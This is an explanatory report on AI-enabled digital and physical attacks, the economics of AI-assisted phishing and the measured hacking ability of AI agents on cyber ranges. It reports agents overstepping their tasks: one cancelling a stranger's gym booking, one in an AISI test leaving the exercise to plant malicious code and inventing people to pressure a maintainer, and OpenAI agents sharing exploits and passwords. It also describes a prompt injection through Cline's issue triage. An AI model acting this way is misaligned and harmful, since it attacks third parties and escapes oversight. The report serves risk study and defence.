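# Digital and physical security risks from advanced AI, and the case for making them a research priority

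## Security risks from AI: basic ideas and terms

People can use artificial intelligence (AI) to break into computers or to harm other people and their property. They can also trick, tamper with or steal AI systems, and some AI systems have carried out attacks that nobody asked for. Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues from universities, companies and non-profit groups wrote an early survey of how people could misuse AI, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. Reports of such attacks have since become more frequent and more detailed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce.

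### Security and safety

Engineers usually define safety as protection against accidents and security as protection against an adversary who intends harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver computes again on arrival. If noise has garbled the message, the two numbers will almost always differ. But the checksum is useless against someone who rewrites the message in transit, because they can also compute a new checksum. Detecting this tampering requires a code that depends on a secret key.

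Unlike noise, attackers adapt to the defence. Singhal (2026) therefore concludes in *The Conscience Fallacy* that safety work can stop, at least for a while, once the remaining risk is one society tolerates, but that work against an adaptive adversary has no such stopping point.

Not everyone uses "safety" and "security" this way. Bengio and colleagues call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, including harm through malicious misuse, so their definition includes much of what engineers would call security. By contrast, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025 and, as Singhal notes, refocused it on national security and crime. Separating safety from security by intent is more useful for choosing defences, though the two kinds of failure can still overlap. If somebody hijacks a self-driving car and it crashes, a security failure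 has caused a safety failure.

AI agents make the distinction even harder to draw. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). Older chatbots produced one reply at a time, whereas an agent can plan a series of actions, test its own ideas and keep going without constant human input (Live Science, *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?*). In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expected greater autonomy to increase the potential for serious misuse and for accidents in which an assistant misreads its instructions.

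Some later incidents fit neither description well. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a man who asked his agent to move him up a gym's waiting list. The agent found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it used this flaw to remove a stranger from the list. This was an accident for the man, who hadn't asked for it, but the gym was hacked and needs the same repair it would need against a human hacker.

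Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, classify such cases by who the adversary is. In misuse, it is the user. In misalignment, it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. They use "knowingly" broadly, to cover even habits that a model picked up in training, so the word doesn't imply human-like malice. In a mistake, there is no adversary. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. One of their defences against misalignment, borrowed from computer security, is to treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can reach and monitoring what it does.

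Singhal dislikes this way of talking. People supply a model's training data, set limits on its behaviour and connect it to tools, so on this view, saying that a model "went rogue" treats a gap in human judgement as an act of the machine. That is a reasonable warning about where to lay responsibility, but it matters less to the target of an attack, who has to stop it whoever is responsible.

### Digital and physical security

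Digital security means protecting computers, networks, data and accounts from theft, damage and misuse. Physical security means protecting people, buildings, machines and infrastructure from deliberate physical harm. The two overlap, since a person can hack a machine to hurt somebody with it. Brundage and colleagues add a third domain, political security, which mass surveillance and automated propaganda threaten. This report does not cover it further because it raises questions about speech and government that need separate treatment.

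### Three roles for AI

Attackers can use AI as a tool in both digital and physical attacks. According to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that Claude had automated 80–90% of a Chinese espionage campaign. Brundage and colleagues give a hypothetical physical example in which an assassin slips a cleaning robot in among a ministry's own robots. It sweeps floors like the others until its camera detects the finance minister, then drives up to her and explodes. In such attacks, it matters how much the AI added. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than without it.

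AI systems can also be the target of attacks. One common method is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text or images where an AI system will read them, so that it follows the attacker instead of its user. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site on computer crime, described such an attack on Cline, an AI assistant for programmers. Cline's makers had set up an AI system to sort incoming problem reports, which anyone could file. A prompt injection through this opening led to a rogue AI agent on thousands of computers, with full access and without the owners' consent. Attacks can also use physical objects. Brundage and colleagues point out that small changes to the image of a stop sign, which a human driver would ignore, can make a self-driving car's software mistake it for something else.

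Attackers can also tamper with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves in a way they chose, which is called data poisoning. Or they can steal the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let them run the model and alter it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so attackers don't need to steal them.

An AI system can also attack a target that nobody told it to attack, while working on a task that somebody gave it. In July 2026, AISI gave agents a hacking exercise inside a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent went outside the exercise and tried to insert malicious code into a real software project, inventing several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block such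 behaviour, so the incident shows that an agent can do this but gives little idea of how often one would in ordinary use.

There seems to be no public case of an uninstructed attack in the physical domain. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) reports that the agents used a German website to pass messages, while people sabotaged German power equipment. A physical case is easy to imagine, such as an agent in charge of a factory disabling an alarm because it keeps halting production.

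### How an intrusion works

Another invented story from Brundage and colleagues illustrates an ordinary intrusion. Jackie manages a company's security robot from her office computer. Attackers who want her password use an AI system to work out, from what she has posted online about herself, that she likes model trains. She sees an advert for a train set, requests a brochure, and opens it when it arrives by email. The brochure contains malware, which is software made to do harm. When she next logs in to the robot's controls, the malware copies her username and password and sends them to the attackers, who put them up for sale. The buyer will be able to do anything with the robot that Jackie can.

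When opening a brochure harms a computer, the cause is typically a vulnerability in the program that displays it. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker could use, and the code or method that uses it is an exploit. Once the program's makers learn of the flaw, they can write a patch, a change to the software that removes it, but the patch protects Jackie's computer only after somebody installs it there. A flaw the makers don't yet know about is called a zero-day vulnerability, because they have had zero days to fix it. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) points out that much of present-day defence assumes there is time to patch after a vulnerability becomes known. If AI can write exploits much faster than people do, there will be less time to patch.

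The whole sequence, from choosing Jackie to taking over the robot, is an attack chain. In principle, the defender has to break only one link to stop the attack. If the robot's controls had required a second proof of identity, such as a code from Jackie's phone, the stolen password would probably have been of little use. In practice, defense is harder because attackers can target many people like Jackie and need to succeed with only one.

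AI can strengthen both attackers and defenders. A program that searches software for vulnerabilities is dual-use, meaning useful for both harmful and beneficial ends, because it can help the software's owner patch flaws or help a thief break in. Brundage and colleagues apply the term to the whole field, writing that AI is "dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is". The net effect on security depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a change in technology helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

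### From computers to machinery

Jackie's robot is a small example of a digital break-in with physical results. Larger ones involve industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and production lines. Sensors measure something, such as the pressure in a pipe. A controller compares the reading with its target and opens or closes a valve to correct any difference, while human operators watch the readings on a screen. An attacker who can rewrite the controller's program can drive the equipment outside its limits, and if they can also falsify the readings, they can keep the operators from noticing.

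Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, to damage them while showing the operators normal readings. As Brundage and colleagues observe, it could not receive commands once it had reached computers cut off from the internet, so its makers had to program its decisions in advance.

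### What AI agents can do in late 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that agents could reliably complete coding tasks about half an hour long. Reliable completion is a stricter measure, but most of the difference is due to progress since then. Agents have also become better at hacking, which AISI measures on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising or measuring attacks. One range reproduces a 32-step attack on a company, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it, and by July AISI was testing a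 newer one, Mythos 5. Agents can also work on a task for a long time and cooperate with each other. Axios reported that agents at the AI company OpenAI spent weeks exploiting the company's own test systems, leaving each other messages with exploits and passwords, before they hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Criminals and spies have such systems too. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic was describing groups of agents that scouted targets, broke in and stole data.

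### Kinds of evidence

No single method can show how large these risks are. Reasoned forecasts, like the one from 2018, describe what could happen and why, including attacks that nobody has yet tried. Tests measure what a model can do under set conditions, but Bengio and colleagues caution that the results don't reliably predict real-world risk, partly because models have become better at telling a test from real use.

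Researchers need human participants to find out whether AI makes people more dangerous. In a randomised trial, they give AI to a randomly chosen group of participants and withhold it from the rest. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. Experiments on robots, vehicles and other machines test whether attacks that work in theory also work on real devices.

Records of flaws and attacks show what people have found and done outside the laboratory, and roughly how the numbers are changing, but they cover only cases that were noticed and reported. Incident reports describe how one event unfolded but are a poor guide to frequency, partly because nobody has settled what to count. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database lists 30 incidents since 2022, yet Mawson also reports that OpenAI alone disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms. AISI's July case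 can be counted as one incident, 10 of 122 test runs, or 19 separate actions. Expert surveys show what specialists believe and what they would work on first, and are most useful for events too rare or too new to have left any record.

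## How AI lowers the cost of attacks

Much of the work in an attack is ordinary labour, such as choosing a target, researching them, writing a convincing message and answering the reply. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to do a growing share of this work at very little cost, and they based their 2018 forecasts on that expectation. They considered only technology that had at least been demonstrated in research or that seemed plausible within five years.

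### Six properties of AI and three forecasts

The argument begins with six properties of AI. One is that AI is dual-use, so researchers may not be able to avoid helping attackers simply by choosing harmless projects. For example, a drone that can deliver parcels by itself needs much the same abilities as one that delivers explosives.

AI systems also tend to be efficient and scalable, which Brundage and colleagues count as a single property. A system is efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person. It is scalable if adding computing power or making copies of it lets it do the task many more times. Face recognition is both, since a trained system can watch many extra cameras for much less than it would cost to hire people to do so.

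Four other properties of AI also affect security. AI can exceed human ability at some tasks, as it already has at chess and Go. It can give attackers anonymity and psychological distance, because someone who sends an autonomous weapon needn't be at the scene or look at the victim. New methods spread quickly, and in 2018 researchers often reproduced each other's algorithms within days or weeks. Lastly, AI systems have unsolved weaknesses, such as vulnerability to data poisoning, that put anyone who relies on these systems at risk.

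Brundage and colleagues derive three forecasts from these properties, all of which hold only if nobody develops adequate defences. The first is that existing threats will expand. When efficient tools spread, more people have the resources to carry out a given attack. When the tools also scale, people who already had the resources can attack more often. Both changes make more targets worth attacking.

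The main example is spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages, each tailored to its recipient, to trick people into giving up information or money. Russian hackers sent tailored messages carrying malware to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department, which probably took a great deal of work. By 2018, researchers at the security company ZeroFox had built a system that wrote tailored tweets automatically, and many recipients clicked on the links in them.

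Brundage and colleagues also expect anonymity and distance to make some people more willing to attack. This is the weakest step in the argument. They point out that military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets, frequently develop post-traumatic stress. That suggests that watching a victim is distressing even from far away, but not that this distress stops many would-be attackers.

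The second forecast is that new threats will appear. Some would depend on AI having abilities that people lack. Few people can imitate a stranger's voice convincingly, and no team of pilots could choose a path for every drone in a large swarm. Others would exploit the weaknesses of AI systems. If one system controls many robots, a successful attack on it could make them all fail at once.

The third forecast by Brundage and colleagues is that the typical attack will become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit the weaknesses of AI systems. AI makes attackers' usual trade-off between reach and quality less severe. Generic phishing makes money despite a tiny success rate because it reaches so many people, while spear phishing works better but takes too long to use on everybody.

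### The cost threshold

An attack for money is worth attempting if the chance of success times the payoff exceeds the cost of the attempt. The smallest payoff that makes a target worth attacking is therefore the cost divided by the chance of success.

In a hypothetical example, a fraudster spends $50 worth of time on each tailored message, and 5% of the messages work. Only targets worth more than $1,000 ($50 divided by 0.05) justify the effort. If AI writes an equally good message for $0.10, that threshold falls to $2, which almost anyone with a bank account exceeds. Even if the AI's messages worked only 1% of the time, the threshold would be $10.

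Real figures also show AI lowering the cost of attacks, though less dramatically. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested phishing emails on 101 volunteers. An AI system researched and wrote some of the emails by itself, and 54% of the people who received those clicked on the link, the same share as for emails by human experts, though the groups were small, at about 25 people each. Researching a person and writing to them by hand took about 34 minutes, while the AI did both for about four cents.

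The researchers assumed that 2.35% of clicks would lead to a payment, a rate they borrowed from legitimate online marketing, and they valued each payment at $136. At American wages, their figures imply that the expert's email breaks even only if a payment is worth about $1,360, compared with about $50 for the AI's email. Most of that $50 is needed to cover the one minute of human time they allowed for each AI email. Without that minute, the threshold would be about $4.

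Building the tool also takes time, which the researchers valued at $16,120 in their own case. An attacker on Russian wages would recover this expense after writing to about 10,000 people. Anyone who can copy the tool avoids most of it, so it matters how quickly methods spread. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating a message at $0.002–0.004, which is so low that further price cuts hardly matter.

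Low costs also help attackers who don't know whom to attack. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. He classed spear phishing as non-scalable because the attacker had to research each person. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, non-scalable attacks reach fewer people, so the attacker has to find victims whose value is above average and visible from outside.

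Such people are hard to find. Suppose one person in 10,000 would fall for a fraud and yield $1,000, and each attempt costs $50. The fraudster needs one success in 20 attempts to break even. Herley shows that to reach that rate, the fraudster would have to find a visible trait about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everybody else. He thinks this difficulty protects most people most of the time. But at $0.10 per attempt, the fraudster needs only one success in 10,000, and could get that by choosing names at random.

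*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to software. Finding a usable flaw in a program with 10,000 users costs less than finding one in a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less, so attackers have concentrated on popular programs. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could make obscure programs worth attacking too. The models' mistakes matter less here than in most jobs. If 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the income.

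AI could also let criminals tailor extortion to each victim after a break-in. Ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files until they pay, treats every victim alike because nobody can afford to read a million people's files. Carlini and colleagues had language models read half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. One model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional scanning program. A model also found evidence of an executive's affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. However, the conventional program cost only $1.50 to run, against $60–100 for the cheapest models. AI is far cheaper than human labour, but where ordinary software already does most of a job, AI is worth its higher price only if it finds something valuable that the software misses.

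### Why physical attacks get cheaper more slowly

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drone and its payload cost $2,000, a trained pilot costs $500, and half of all attacks succeed. The attack is worthwhile for someone who values success at more than $5,000. (For a terrorist, the value of success is what they would be willing to spend to achieve it.) If free software replaces the pilot, the threshold falls by a fifth, to $4,000, whereas the threshold for the fraudulent message fell by a factor of 500. The attacker still has to buy the hardware, and usually loses it in the attack.

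This calculation leaves out some of what AI could change. Software that aimed better would raise the chance of success, and doubling that chance would halve the threshold. One person could also launch 100 drones without recruiting 100 pilots, any of whom might talk to the police. Hardware is also getting cheaper, independently of AI. Brundage and colleagues note that cheap hobby drones, flown by people, had already let the Islamic State launch attacks from the air.

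Even so, they expected physical defences to fall behind, and contrasted them with spam filters. Google can improve one filter using data from all its users, and everyone who uses its email service benefits. A net, radar or laser protects only the place where it is installed, and physical attacks can happen anywhere. Airports and military bases can afford such equipment, but most crowded public places can't, and many people live in countries that can't pay for much of it.

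Defenders also need an acceptable cost-exchange ratio, which compares what they spend to stop an attack with what the attacker spends to launch it. If stopping a $1,000 drone takes a $10,000 missile (again, invented numbers), an attacker who keeps launching drones can bankrupt the defender even if every drone is stopped.

The contrast with digital defence has exceptions. Brundage and colleagues note that DJI made about 70% of consumer drones, and that manufacturers can program drones to avoid areas such as the airspace around airports. Like a spam filter, this is a central defence, but it doesn't stop drones that people build or modify themselves. Centralisation doesn't solve everything online either. Many people never install patches, and an attacker can buy antivirus software and practise against it.

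### The scenarios

Brundage and colleagues listed attacks that might follow, warning that some might not prove possible within five years. In the digital attacks, criminals could use AI to write tailored messages and fake websites, find vulnerabilities, write exploits and react to a defender's moves during a break-in. AI could also estimate which victims are rich and likely to pay, process the payments and negotiate with people whose files ransomware has locked. Crowds of bots that click at human speed could overwhelm a website. Other attackers could poison an AI system's training data, or send a company's model enough queries to learn how to copy it.

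One of the paper's scenarios involves invented ransomware called WannaLaugh. Researchers improve the automatic tools for finding software flaws, and big companies use them to strengthen their defences. A year or two later, organised criminals adopt the same tools and keep adding new exploits to WannaLaugh. Fully patched computers mostly resist it, but older phones, laptops and household devices don't, and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each to get their data back. The countermeasures that stop the outbreak also ruin millions of devices.

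In the physical scenarios, terrorists turn commercial drones and self-driving vehicles into weapons, as in the story of the exploding cleaning robot. Self-aiming rifles let an untrained person shoot like a sniper. One person attacks with many armed drones, or a swarm of robots coordinates its own surveillance and attack. Because the machines need no further instructions, they can strike long after the attacker has left, or in places radio signals can't reach.

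The five years ended in February 2023. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the 2018 forecasts, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, covered the coming decade, and in it co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke of "the next five to ten years". A kind of attack that still hasn't appeared by late 2026 has therefore missed the five-year deadline but could still meet the ten-year one.

### When the message isn't the bottleneck

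Reducing the labour an attack requires matters much less if something else was holding attackers back. Florêncio and Herley (2016) argue in *Phishing and Money Mules* that this was the case in bank fraud. American banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a theft, so a thief with a stolen password needs a money mule, often an unwitting one, to receive the money and forward it irreversibly. For example, a thief might take $100 from an account, with the mule keeping $10 as commission. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes $100 back from the mule, who bears a $90 loss while the thief keeps the money.

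Florêncio and Herley think stolen passwords sold for a small fraction of the money in the accounts because mules are hard to recruit and don't last long. They also noted that 40% of phishing sites in 2007 targeted PayPal, while the four largest American investment firms together attracted less than 1%. Those firms held far more money, but it was much harder to get out. If a gang has ten mules and each can empty two accounts before the bank notices, the gang can rob only 20 accounts, whether it has stolen 100 passwords or 10,000, so better phishing emails won't help it rob more.

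More recent evidence supports them. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They found that AI had not greatly reduced the skill a beginner needs, partly because beginners could already get ready-made attack scripts. The bigger obstacles to growth were administration, turning stolen goods into cash and dealing with customers. Criminals used AI mainly to run fake accounts, write approach emails and commit frauds such as romance scams. But the study didn't cover governments or serious organised crime, and it was published in March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

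Physical attacks also have bottlenecks. Most developed countries restrict access to explosives fairly effectively, and an autonomous drone is of little use for a bombing without them. However, these restrictions do not prevent attacks that need no explosives, such as crashing a hijacked vehicle into a crowd.

The objection applies to some attacks more than others. A spy who wants documents only needs to get into the computer and has no money to launder. Ransomware victims can pay in cryptocurrency, so the attacker doesn't need a money mule. AI might also take over some of the dull work that Hughes and colleagues describe, as the scenario of automated payments and negotiations assumed.

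Each step of an attack is therefore worth examining separately. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, starts from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selects seven typical kinds of attack. It then uses breach records and interviews with experts to identify the steps that take attackers the most time, money or skill. The paper argues that AI is most dangerous where it greatly reduces what those steps require. It suggests tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists track inflation with a basket of groceries, and updating the basket as attackers change their methods. I think the 2018 argument should be read the same way, because the cost of an attack can't fall below the cost of the steps that AI leaves untouched.

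### What the forecasts imply for 2026

If existing threats have expanded, there should be more attacks and more attackers, including people with little skill and people who don't speak their victims' language. Tailored attacks should reach small businesses and ordinary people, and attackers should be exploiting flaws in obscure software as well as popular programs. Physical attacks should have grown more slowly, and mostly where the hardware was already cheap. If the bottleneck objection is right, attempts at bank fraud should have risen much faster than losses from it.

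The forecast of new threats is easier to check, because one well-documented case can show that a kind of attack exists. Such a case could be a fraud using a cloned voice, an attack by a self-steering drone swarm, or an attack outside the laboratory that worked by deceiving an AI system.

Testing the third forecast requires measuring proportions, because the number of attacks could rise without any change in the typical attack. If the forecast is right, tailored messages should make up a larger share of all phishing, a larger share of attempts should succeed, and investigators should identify the culprit less often. Attacks that exploit weaknesses in AI systems should also make up a growing share of all attacks.

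All three forecasts are hard to test, for two reasons. Investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, ordinary automation or many people working by hand, so records probably miss many AI-assisted attacks. The forecasts also assume inadequate defences, so if a threat doesn't grow, the reasoning may have been wrong or defenders may have stopped the attacks. Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence about what defenders did, as well as counts of attacks.

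## Tests of AI hacking ability

Researchers who run a test know exactly what the AI did, unlike investigators of a real attack, because they choose the model, the target and the tools, and log every command. The simplest way to measure a model's hacking ability is to give it a goal and let it work with no human help until it succeeds or reaches a limit.

A model needs a scaffold to act, which is a program that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. Researchers usually also limit the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, which are on average a little shorter than a word. A better scaffold or a higher token limit can raise a model's score, so a score measures the model in a particular set-up.

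### Puzzles with a hidden answer

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a computer system. The model gets access to the system and some hacking tools. An attempt succeeds if the model submits the flag, which a program can check, and the model's score is the share of its attempts that succeed. AISI grades its challenges from beginner to expert level and gives each model several attempts. No model could solve an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

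Alias Robotics, a company that sells AI security tools, entered an agent in a 2025 hacking contest on industrial control systems. The company's *Case Studies* reports that the agent solved 32 of the 34 challenges in the 24 hours before the company paused it. The agent held first place for an hour and finished in the top ten.

These challenges measure single skills well, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. They are less like a real intrusion, because the organisers have planted a weakness for contestants to find. People often publish solutions to old challenges, so a model's training data may include them.

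### Flaws in real software

*CyberGym*, a benchmark that Wang, Shi and colleagues published in 2025, uses 1,507 known flaws from 188 real software projects. The model gets a program's unpatched code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. An automatic check counts the answer as correct if the input crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one.

The best combination of model and scaffold scored 11.9% when the benchmark appeared. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 83% for Mythos Preview. But the description tells the model what to look for, and crashing a program is usually only the first step in taking it over.

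The US military research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge for two years, and seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their AI systems had to find and patch flaws in open-source software, with no human help and no descriptions of the flaws. Together they found 54 of 70 flaws (77%) and patched 43.

DARPA had planted all 70 flaws, which made it possible to calculate the percentage found. The 77% combines the finds of all seven teams, and no single system did as well. The systems also found 18 real flaws, which suggests that the skill carries over to programmers' ordinary mistakes. How well it carries over is unclear, because nobody knows how many real flaws the programs contained. The teams also combined language models with older bug-finding tools, so the result doesn't measure AI models alone.

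The security company Irregular tests models on current software and devices, looking for vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that this OpenAI model found and exploited several zero-day vulnerabilities that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile systems. The drawback is again that nobody knows how many vulnerabilities there are to find, so when a model finds nothing, it may have failed or there may have been nothing it could use.

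### AI against professional testers

Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. In 2024, XBOW, a company that sells automated testing, gave five testers 40 hours for 104 web-security exercises. In *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*, the company reported that the most senior tester solved 85%, and that its own system solved the same share in 28 minutes. However, the exercises were self-contained, and XBOW had a commercial interest in the result.

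*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) later compared ten professionals with several AI agents at finding vulnerabilities in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were correct. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional.

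ARTEMIS could investigate many machines at once, which is a big advantage on such a large network. It also raised more false alarms than the professionals and had trouble with programs that need a mouse and a screen. The ten professionals were too few to represent their profession, and they had limited time on an unfamiliar network. But the agents ran on models from 2025, which newer ones have far surpassed.

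### How long a task a model can finish

Researchers can put tests of very different difficulty on one scale by asking how long each task takes a human expert. A model's success rate usually falls as tasks get longer. METR, a research non-profit, calculates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate drops to a chosen level, such as 50% or 80%.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. This means the model would succeed four times out of five at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself may take much more or less time.

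In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, it had revised this to a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Other groups have found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research, in which ten security professionals took part. Lyptus put the doubling time at 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The best models it tested had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take an expert about three hours. For software engineering in general, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results. These estimates use different sets of tasks but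 the same basic method and many of the same models, so they are not fully independent.

The human times are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12.

Mythos Preview solved all six of these long tasks on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the 2.5-million-token limit. A model that succeeds at every task has no measurable horizon, because its success rate never drops to 80%. AISI could tell that both models were well above the earlier trend, but not how far above it or whether a faster trend had begun. The doubling time of 4.7 months therefore describes progress up to February 2026, and the pace since then is uncertain.

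### Why whole attacks are harder

An intrusion involves many steps, so even a small chance of failure at each one adds up. If an attack has 32 steps, the attacker gets one try at each, and each works 90% of the time, only about 3% of attempts succeed. At 99% per step, 72% do. This is a rough estimate because real attackers can retry and take detours, but it shows how an AI model could do well on puzzles and still nearly always fail at a complete attack. It also shows that such a model could start to succeed often after a modest gain in reliability.

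In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. The systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were in the attack and failed to recover from simple errors.

Results on AISI's cyber ranges were similar at the time. In The Last Ones, the 32-step range, the attacker starts inside the network, and AISI counts how many steps a model completes. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model from before April, completed 16 steps on average and never finished all 32.

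Mythos Preview finished three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI then received a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model, which finished six of ten. GPT-5.5 finished three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck.

A stronger sign of progress came from Cooling Tower, AISI's range built around an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) divides the attack on this range into seven steps, and the best models before Mythos Preview completed fewer than two on average. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to complete the attack, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so AISI didn't treat the failure as evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete the attack,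 succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Both ranges are small networks with deliberate weaknesses and no defenders. Cooling Tower is also a simulation, so a success there doesn't show what would happen to real machinery, which often has separate safety devices and people watching it.

### A network with no planted way in

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on digital security, reviewed the design. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its builders did not deliberately leave a route for an attacker, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

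According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the company in the test range has separate account systems for its corporate, management and research networks. Administrators use a dedicated computer for sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the machines monitors for malicious activity.

Each model started on a computer with hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no username or password. Its goal was to obtain a scrambled copy of the password for the main administrator account in the research network, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. AISI gave it no other guidance.

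*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

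The model succeeded in all 12 attempts. It may still fail sometimes, but if its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time.

AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Zorz notes that none of AISI's earlier ranges had produced this behaviour. It matters because an attacker who can only use known techniques cannot make progress against a network with no known weakness.

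But the range was easier than AISI had intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach the protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI had also turned off some of Windows' built-in protections, which didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. Nobody has yet published a run with these problems fixed, so it's unclear how much they helped the models.

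Even with that allowance, the February finding no longer holds for small networks without human defenders. Within a few months, models went from never finishing The Last Ones to finishing it more than half the time. Two models finished Zero Energy, which was better protected, in every completed run. An agent can now keep track of a long attack, recover from its mistakes and invent a method when familiar ones fail. AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached "Critical", the company's threshold for dangerous hacking ability. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says the progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

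### Defenders who respond

No human defender fought back in any of these ranges. On The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team watched the network and no AI responded to the attack. During a 15-hour run, a security team would have time to notice strange activity and could then disconnect a machine or change the passwords. These ranges did not test whether the models could avoid attention if they needed to.

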